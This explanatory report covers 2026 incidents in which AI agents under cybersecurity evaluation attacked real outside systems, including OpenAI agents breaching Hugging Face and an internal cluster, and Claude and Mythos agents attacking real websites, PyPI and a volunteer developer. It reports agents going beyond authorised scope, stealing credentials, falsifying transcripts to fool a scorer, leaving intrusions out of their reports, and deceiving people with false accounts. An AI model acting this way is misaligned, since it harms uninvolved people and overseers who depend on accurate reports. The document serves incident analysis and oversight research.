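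Agents moved some of this material out of Hugging Face's private storage but kept it on the company's website. For instance, they encrypted one of the benchmark archives and uploaded it in pieces to a public dataset where other agents could collect it. On 13 July they also altered a private source code repository and proposed adding the change to the company's software. The proposal was closed without being accepted, so the change never reached a product.

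OpenAI found that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four outside services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the attack. OpenAI saw no evidence of wider damage to these services and says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Both statements are OpenAI's own, and METR's investigation did not cover the security side of the incident.

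### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had identified the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents and traced the start of the attack to a malicious dataset. Hugging Face wrote in the announcement, quoted by Scientific American, that the language model behind the attack was "still not known". The company said its own AI systems were integral to detecting and investigating the breach.

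OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

On 19 July, shortly after noon, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity around the package service. Within six hours the company began stopping its ExploitGym runs. It did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until the next day, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

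That first announcement stated that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the August report, the alert came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out, and it concerned a break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

OpenAI corrected and extended its account over the following weeks. In July it described the main model as "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The same update disclosed the four outside accounts. OpenAI's full report, published on 26 August, the same day as METR's, includes the earlier message boards and the alert of 27 June.

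### The effect on the scores

The attack could not have raised any agent's score. An agent that had calculated a flag would have passed by submitting it, even if its task was impossible and it had never contacted Hugging Face. Learning more about the scorer could not have helped, because the check that the agents were trying to get past did not exist. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

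The agents' scores are less clear. METR did not look closely at what they submitted, and many of the most active agents stopped before they could submit anything. Any agent that submitted a calculated flag would have passed, and OpenAI's scorer could not have distinguished that flag from one obtained by a real exploit. Wang and colleagues' judge had rejected many captured flags, so without such a judge, a pass rate from the July runs is weak evidence of how many targets the agents could exploit in the intended way.

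The scorer in OpenAI's evaluation did not enforce the written rule, but the agents did not know this, and they attacked another company to get around the rule. If they had known how the scorer worked, many might have submitted their calculated flags on 9 July. OpenAI would then have had inflated scores and possibly no break-in. The scorer in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had a similar gap. It could not check the method, so it had let an agent pass without earning it.

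### The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems

The break-in that led to the alert of 19 July was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, although both involved some of the same tests. That day agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of connected computers, and read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. In one test run the agents used another unreleased model, a relative of Astra, which was to be OpenAI's next public model. These agents found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. METR's investigation does not cover events after 13 July.

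OpenAI published a follow-up on 10 November about five agents from that day. 字母榜's *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology outlet, summarises its findings. The agents had permission to attack their assigned targets but not the systems that hosted them. Some targets had stopped responding, and agents looked for ways to repair or restart them. In the package service they found messages, code and credentials from earlier runs, which led them to the system that automatically builds and tests software for OpenAI's research cluster. All five ran commands there with the highest privileges.

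Some agents used this access to repair a broken target and then returned to the task. Others changed the test's settings, or read logs and scoring code that agents cannot normally see. OpenAI had compared a similar repair by the o1-preview agent in 2024 to ordinary troubleshooting, but the comparison fits less well here. One agent noted in its reasoning that it was going beyond what the test allowed, but carried on after deciding that the system, which was real, was probably a simulation. Two agents left the unauthorised access out of their final answers. Another admitted to it at the end and declined to describe its attack, but it had recognised the problem much earlier and kept going.

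The follow-up gives the total number of agents, which the reports on the Hugging Face attack do not. The two test runs of 19 July involved 17,960 agents, so the five that gained top-level access amount to about one in 3,600. However, only 79 agents read any of the messages left by earlier runs. If all five were among those 79, which seems likely but which the commentary does not state, about 6 percent of the agents that read the messages gained top-level access. They did so without working as a large group, since OpenAI could confirm only two extended conversations between agents in these runs.

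## Why the OpenAI agents passed the limits of their task

The written instructions for ExploitGym allowed every agent to use only the given flaw. To find out why the agents that attacked Hugging Face went past this limit, METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Models of this kind write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is better evidence of a motive than a model's later answers about its conduct, because the agent wrote it at the time and used it to choose the next step. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning a plan to cheat, the model might learn to stop mentioning the plan and cheat anyway.

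The agents also seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning. They put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, and they planned this openly in their chains of thought. METR searched for agents that also planned to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. An agent hiding its motives is unlikely to have written down a plan to fake its transcript.

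Written reasoning can still be incomplete. An agent may follow a habit from training that it never mentions. If it lists several reasons for a step, the list does not show which of them led the agent to take it.

### How the investigators worked

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first, at the end of July, they received about 285 transcripts in two batches. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second, in early August, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

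For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time it included every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the main message board. METR repeated its check on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. It traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and nearly all the others to a likely author. The final set is therefore close to complete for the main board, but some of the findings come from the earlier, selected set.

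The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol run twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. A second agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, then wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked selected passages by hand, but the reading agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR says it often had to defer to the agents' judgement.

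METR reports that one reading agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised the case in which an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another reading agent review the case, and it replied that the third agent might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR suspects that its report is too charitable about deception as a result, and that it may exaggerate how well the agents worked together.

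### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Early accounts described the attack as a theft of answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the week after OpenAI's disclosure, said the models had broken in "to steal the answers to a benchmark". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called it a textbook example of an AI trying to succeed at its task in unintended ways.

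METR tested the first of these ideas on 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. on 11 July, the peak hour for joining. Its reading agents tagged every motive they found in each agent's reasoning, so one agent could have several.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
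| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's own target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The reading agents also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30 percent.

These figures are approximate because METR did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and the two leading motives overlap. An agent might want the record of another run because it contained a working exploit, or because it gave clues about how the scorer graded such runs. The 100 agents had also joined after a method for reading Hugging Face's files was already on the board, so their motives may differ from those of the agents that started the search.

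OpenAI instead calls agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also reports in the same post that many agents were still working on Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts therefore differ more on which motive mattered most than on the facts.

METR's account fits the mass attack of 11 July better than OpenAI's. The agents on the board could already calculate their flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI's account fits the beginning of the search. The agent that took over the CyberGym application on 9 July was looking for solutions, and OpenAI found that, the evening before, agents had asked on the board for public evaluation material on Hugging Face. "Stealing the answers"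 therefore fairly describes how the search began, but probably not what most of the later participants wanted.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first agent to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned that the records of earlier runs might contain something new even if all those runs had failed. The board's main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, which would have let agents replace the targets with easier ones. The coordinator recognised that this was unlikely, and METR could not work out why some agents believed it. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seems to have lost interest in the attack.

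### What the agents knew

Astral Codex Ten pointed out in July that OpenAI had not released the information needed to tell whether the model "knew" it was doing wrong. METR's transcripts contain some of that information. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". It added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it, and decided to continue.

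METR found many statements like these and no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. The agents it checked therefore probably did not simply misunderstand the task. METR's searches don't measure how many agents understood the limit, because each covered only 10 to 30 transcripts from the set that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion.

Some agents declined to take part in the attack. METR describes one that recognised another agent's uploads as malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical and left, and mentions some that took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Neither METR nor OpenAI says how many agents refused. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, so at most 53 of them stayed out, and some of those may have been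 busy with something else rather than refusing.

Agents more often objected to one step and continued with the rest, though METR found that even this was rare. An agent that had obtained a key to Hugging Face's servers decided not to restart or delete anything, but kept using its stolen credentials. Another agent found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). This second agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first method for reading the company's files.

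METR also searched all its transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to the cheating or the attack. It found none, though between three and six considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no way to reach a human. Some warned the other agents on the message board instead.

The tests had no user for an agent to write to, which partly explains why the agents stayed silent. It doesn't explain why they never looked for another way to contact someone, since they had internet access and had already sent requests to the owners of private datasets. There is little sign that they stayed silent to hide from people. METR's searches found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by humans. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran these searches, and an earlier search for deception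 had missed the faked command outputs in the transcripts.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

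The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22 percent of the benchmark, but OpenAI found that they were 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved before.

Part of this pattern would appear even if impossible tasks did not make agents more willing to cheat. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while one that can't solve it keeps running and has more time to come across the board. Some unsolved tasks may also have been difficult rather than impossible, and the figure does not separate the two. The agents' reasoning helps here, because some of them gave the task's impossibility as a reason for cheating.

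An impossible task was not enough on its own. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 of them would have had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so nearly three quarters of the agents with unsolved tasks would have stayed off it.

The share of agents that used the board also rose with the amount of reasoning. OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow. It attributes the increase to agents trying more and more questionable methods as they ran out of legitimate ones. But a longer run also gives an agent more opportunity to notice the board, which could produce much the same increase.

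OpenAI adds that the agents had no safe way to stop, because honestly reporting that a task was impossible would have earned nothing. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not compare these agents with others that could report a broken task without penalty. A model without that option can also still stop instead of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early on the same benchmark, though their runs lasted two hours at most. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, which fits IM1's training for persistence.

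### Habits from training

Similar behaviour had appeared in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which was impossible because it had no internet access. After a long search for alternatives, it tried and failed to break through the package service to reach the files. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, and it concedes that in training runs of this size it cannot ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

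Other attempts succeeded and earned a reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code, using only the outputs the library returned for the inputs it sent. It found a weakness in the test setup, obtained the original and copied it into its submission. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system and changed the time there. In both cases the reward made the model more likely to do something similar in the future.

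OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to IM1 and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Part of IM1's training took place while the first message board was in use. The agent that started the July board apparently did not know of an earlier one, but it may have learned in training that the package service was a good place to look for help.

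This is good evidence that the habits existed before July and grew during training, but it does not show how much they contributed to the attack. To measure that, OpenAI would need to compare IM1 with a similar model that was not rewarded for cheating, and it has published no such comparison. OpenAI writes only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed". GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, so the tendency was not confined to IM1.

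### The expected judge

The best explanation for why the agents continued once they could calculate their flags is that they believed a judge would check their method. OpenAI calls their behaviour metagaming, which means reasoning explicitly about how a test or training process works in order to get a higher reward.

The belief in a judge does not explain why the agents started to cheat. The founder of the board was already looking for leaked information in the package service before it asked other agents for help, and in May and June agents had broken rules on tasks with no such judge. Even an agent that expected the judge to reject any other method could have acted honestly by concluding that it would fail and stopping.

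The wish for a high score also does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results might help others. The organisers usually recruited agents that had little budget left or had already seen their flags and believed they could no longer pass, so these agents often seemed to be giving up little. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment but agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chances were perhaps "already near zero". However, the agent that had first proposed collecting information about the scorer in this way withdrew its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

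### Influence from other agents

OpenAI describes an agent that held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task covered only the assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. No human had given approval, and the second agent had no more authority than the first.

Cases like this show that a message could overcome an agent's objection, but they don't show how often this happened. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons for joining, and 21 mentioned helping others. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain settings, which may have led them to treat messages on the board as instructions.

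The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent on 11 July, after one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. Messages on the board may have persuaded agents to join, but the board also gave every reader working credentials and a tested method, so agents that were already willing might have joined only when the attack became easy. Almost all of these agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, so many could have reached the same decision independently. The agents that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

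The first violations did not require contact with other agents. The agent with the spreadsheet task tried to break into the package service four days before anyone left a note there. Contact mattered more for the scale of what followed, because it made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others.

### Causes that occurred together

A typical agent in the attack had an unsolved task, a large budget and a board full of other agents' messages. It had been trained to persist and collaborate, believed its judge was strict, and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products. Because these conditions mostly occurred together, the transcripts cannot show what would have happened if one had been absent.

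Researchers could test the possible causes by giving the same model solvable and impossible tasks, with and without messages from other agents, and varying the budget separately. METR could not run this experiment because it had no access to IM1, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. OpenAI later ran a comparison in which its production setup greatly reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure, but that setup differs from the test conditions in several ways at once.

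Without such experiments, it is hard to say whether removing the impossible tasks would have prevented the attack or only delayed it. It is particularly hard to separate the effects of persistence from those of long runs, and the effects of persuasion from those of the tools that other agents shared. There is better evidence that the agents' use of the board was closely tied to unsolved tasks, and that much of what they did there depended on the judge they expected.

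### The terms of the investigation

METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the review but limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. METR says that the agreed period formally began on 26 June, but that it saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when the package service was replaced. The agreement listed seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. It left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

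Critics argue that an investigation on these terms was not independent, since OpenAI could also redact the report and controls whether METR will have similar access after the next incident. They also object to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reader, because the method would have failed when it mattered most if the model had been inclined to protect other agents. METR concedes this point, though it noticed no case of the model lying.

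METR discloses most of the other constraints. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty of them word for word, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about the text. It stands by its conclusions and says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to them.

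There is some evidence that OpenAI did not dictate METR's findings. When METR found that most of the relevant activity was missing from the first transcripts, OpenAI provided a far more complete set and invited the investigators back. METR also published an account of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's, and it had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, criticizes OpenAI's technical report because, unlike METR's, it contains almost none of the models' own reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes short excerpts, but METR's report is the fuller public source for what the agents wrote. The evidence that training reinforced the behaviour comes only from OpenAI.

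## Incidents with an unstated limit or a misdescribed setting

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a written rule about method, and some noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it. Other agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 had inaccurate or incomplete information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrongly told its agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access. AISI deliberately gave its agents a real internet connection but did not tell them what they must not do with it. It is harder to tell whether these agents were gaming their tasks, had made honest mistakes, or had crossed a limit that a careful person would have recognized without being told.

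### Anthropic's review

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked for similar incidents in 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which an agent could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents across six runs. In four of those runs, the agent attacked the same organisation.

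Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the capture-the-flag tasks for all six runs. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as an offline simulation and set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, so the agents could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment. As usual in such tests, the filters that protect Anthropic's products were off, but the models still had their ordinary safety training.

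The first search missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, a single run from January, which it found while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

### A real company with the fictional target's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a made-up company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the live website of a real business with a nearly identical name. It broke in, downloaded user records and chat histories, and deleted an account.

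The agent called the website real in its reasoning, as the agents in the other three runs eventually did, and none of them stopped for that reason. In two of the four runs, the agent reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic's researchers cut the transcript off at various points and questioned the model. It answered yes 89 percent of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75 percent of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not have permission.

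The researchers also re-ran the model many times from the same point in the transcript, with and without edits, to see whether the edits changed what it did. With no edit, it acted against the real website in about 69 percent of re-runs. Adding a record that showed the business had existed for years made almost no difference. Adding a notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model only read from the site without changing anything. Adding a note from the operator forbidding access lowered the rate to zero.

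Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have been right about the website but wrong about its permission to attack it, which supports the view that it made an honest mistake. The names matched, and exercises of this kind often imitate real companies. But in the re-runs, the agent questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5 percent of the time. A human tester who had been told that the network was offline would have wondered why it contained a working business with 433 users. Specification gaming is a poor description of this case because the flag was in the simulated application, so attacking an unrelated company's database could not have completed even the literal task.

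Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the names matched. Irregular's engineers believed they had invented the company. They normally check fictional names against existing businesses and websites, but the real domain was not widely known and they missed it. Irregular ran the same scenario for several AI companies, and models from more than one of them attacked the site.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told an OpenAI model it had no internet access, as in Anthropic's tests. The model got into a real website through a basic security weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation but quotes none of the model's reasoning, so it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the model ever noticed that the site was real.

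Irregular says the instructions gave the internal addresses where the agent would find its target, while Anthropic says none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, since giving an agent an address does not forbid it to look elsewhere. But if Irregular is right, the agents had a strong hint that a public website was not the target, and the mistake is harder to excuse.

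Agents may also have inadvertently misled each other. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the site whose names referred to a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. Late in the run, Opus 4.7 was considering whether the exercise's creator had added one of the site's users as the flag.

### A malicious package in a public registry

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, also had to hack a fictional company. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from, and wait for the target to install it. This would have been a good, ordinary solution if the registry had been simulated. Anthropic does not know whether the task's makers intended it but considers that plausible.

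The registry was the real PyPI, and the agent spent most of the session trying to get an account there. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package less than an hour after publication, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter the company's live database.

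Early on, the agent noted that the registry's bot protection looked like the real internet. It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". But it convinced itself that the registry was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted actors.

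Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 percent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, so something about the situation, such as the work it had already put into its plan, influenced how it interpreted them.

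A second experiment casts doubt on how much the belief in a simulation mattered. The researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the agent committed to its plan. The share of re-runs in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of re-runs. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that the difference between a simulated and a real target may not be "operationally meaningful" to an agent if nothing enforces the scope of the test. Some of Mythos 5's reasoning fits this warning. Anthropic found five points at which the model responded to signs that its setting was real by noting that its next step would work either way, though none of these steps was itself harmful.

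The model may still have made an honest mistake. Anthropic had told it something false, and many of its training tasks really had been simulations. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route to publication in every re-run, although in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave hints of unspoken doubt, but the company considers them inconclusive.

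Someone who thinks there is even a 5 percent chance that a registry is real has good reason not to put malware on it, or at least to check first. In one follow-up test, Mythos 5 estimated the chance at about 5 percent, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent when the researchers asked why it was going ahead. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment of the situation both negligent and biased.

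An explicit limit would have helped, but its effect might have faded within a few turns. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since then.

### The model that stopped

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its task as intended until the target machine shut down because its settings limited it to running for 24 hours. The task could then no longer be solved. While looking for the missing target, the agent reached the internet. It tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated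 company. Eventually it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and ended the attack.

In July, Anthropic presented the model's decision to stop as the behaviour it most wanted to see, though it would have liked the model to stop sooner. Re-runs suggest that the decision was more a matter of luck. When the researchers let the model continue from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It might have stopped later in some of the other re-runs, since a small chance of stopping at each step adds up over a long run, but Anthropic does not know whether the decisions are independent enough for that.

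The model gave up much more readily when it had a way to do so. In another set of re-runs, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every one, it ended the task within four turns of finding its target gone. OpenAI had suggested that its agents kept going partly because they had no safe way to stop, but it had no comparison to support this. Anthropic's re-runs provide one for a different model, although they don't show whether the command for ending the task or the promise of no penalty made the difference.

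The January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, shows that agents also need a working way to end a task. The agent had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and used a command to end it, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it believed was part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. The agent began as a careful tester would, but a careful tester who could not log out would have stopped working, and nothing forced the agent to continue attacking.

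### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its makers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two faults in the models themselves. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

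Anthropic still held the test's design partly responsible. It thought the false statement about internet access might have made the models doubt that the systems they saw were real. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas the false description gives the agent a reason to dismiss signs that it has reached real systems.

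In September Anthropic withdrew part of its first report, published in July, which had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic now said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. This criticism is fair, because the July report had treated Mythos 5's reasoning as a plain record of its beliefs.

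The cause of the faults is less clear. Anthropic suspects that they stem partly from flawed training tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. It deliberately trained one model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, and in simulations that model attacked outside infrastructure more readily than the company's released models. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so here. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5's final training omitted a set of exercises, some of which reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company had feared that the exercises made the model lazy, and it now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained with more such exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

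### AISI's test on the open internet

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI tested seven models on two versions of a simulated network. The agents had to break in and retrieve a flag, and they had internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions that it had not authorized and that went beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no such actions in the 44 runs with the other five models.

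The agents had more guidance than those in Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. It did not specify what they could use the internet for. AISI also gave them no instruction against deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed one.

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent could not find a way into the simulated network and searched a public code-hosting site for names connected with the test. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of AISI's technical report, says that the agent found a project whose name contained a keyword from the test. It also found a second developer whose email address shared a term with the network's records. The agent concluded from these coincidences that both people and their projects were part of the exercise.

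The agent proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code, and it contacted both developers under invented names. When a member of the public warned that the change was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second false account to post what looked like an independent review in its favour. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in a diagram from the technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026) on his blog, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the review so that the two comments would not look coordinated. The project's maintainer rejected the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Reuters later traced the warning to a student at the University of Texas at Dallas.

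The deception does not prove that the agent knew it was dealing with real people, because tricking a scripted character in an exercise would require inventing the same names and timing comments just as carefully. AISI says that it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis gives a mixed picture. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026), a follow-up study, asked several models whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model. This suggests bad reasoning rather than a reasonable mistake, although answers to later questions are weak evidence of what an agent thought during a run.

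The test's design partly explains the behaviour. AISI names four contributing factors: the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access without monitoring designed for the test, and the missing instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within its stated scope. Chaos Labs says the prompt listed the intended entry point as out of bounds. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake was not the only cause.

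Most runs with the internet open and the filters off contained no attack on a real target, and only one GPT-5.6 Sol run did, although Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Some of the other models may not have been capable enough to attempt one. The runs also influenced each other, because a Mythos 5 agent had left a working access token in public, and agents in other runs found it and used the same account. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent was one of them, and it may not have taken its two actions without the earlier run.

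Of all the incidents, AISI's is the closest to a breach of an unstated limit that a careful person would have inferred. Professional security testers do not need a rule against tricking strangers into running malware, and the prompt already listed the networks the agent could attack. The best argument for the agent is that listing some forbidden systems can make the rest seem allowed. That might excuse signing up for an outside service, but it is a weak excuse for deceiving a volunteer programmer who was targeted because his project shared a keyword with the test.

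Simulated versions of these incidents suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour. Anthropic built tasks whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. The testing program tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake.

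### What the agents had been told

| Tests | Internet access | Limits in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | No direct connection; agents got around the isolation | Use only the given flaw |
| Irregular's tests of Claude and OpenAI models | Agents were told they had none; the connection was open | None on where to look, according to Anthropic |
| AISI's simulated network | Open on purpose | Attack only the listed networks; nothing on using the internet or deceiving people |

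The case for an honest mistake is weakest for the agents at OpenAI, because METR found none that had concluded that Hugging Face was part of the task. It is strongest for Anthropic's agents, because Anthropic had wrongly told them that they were offline. But that false statement cannot be the only cause, since Mythos 5 attacked outsiders both when it had been told that it was offline and when it had deliberately been given a real connection. In AISI's test, it mistook strangers for part of the exercise even though its setting had been described correctly.

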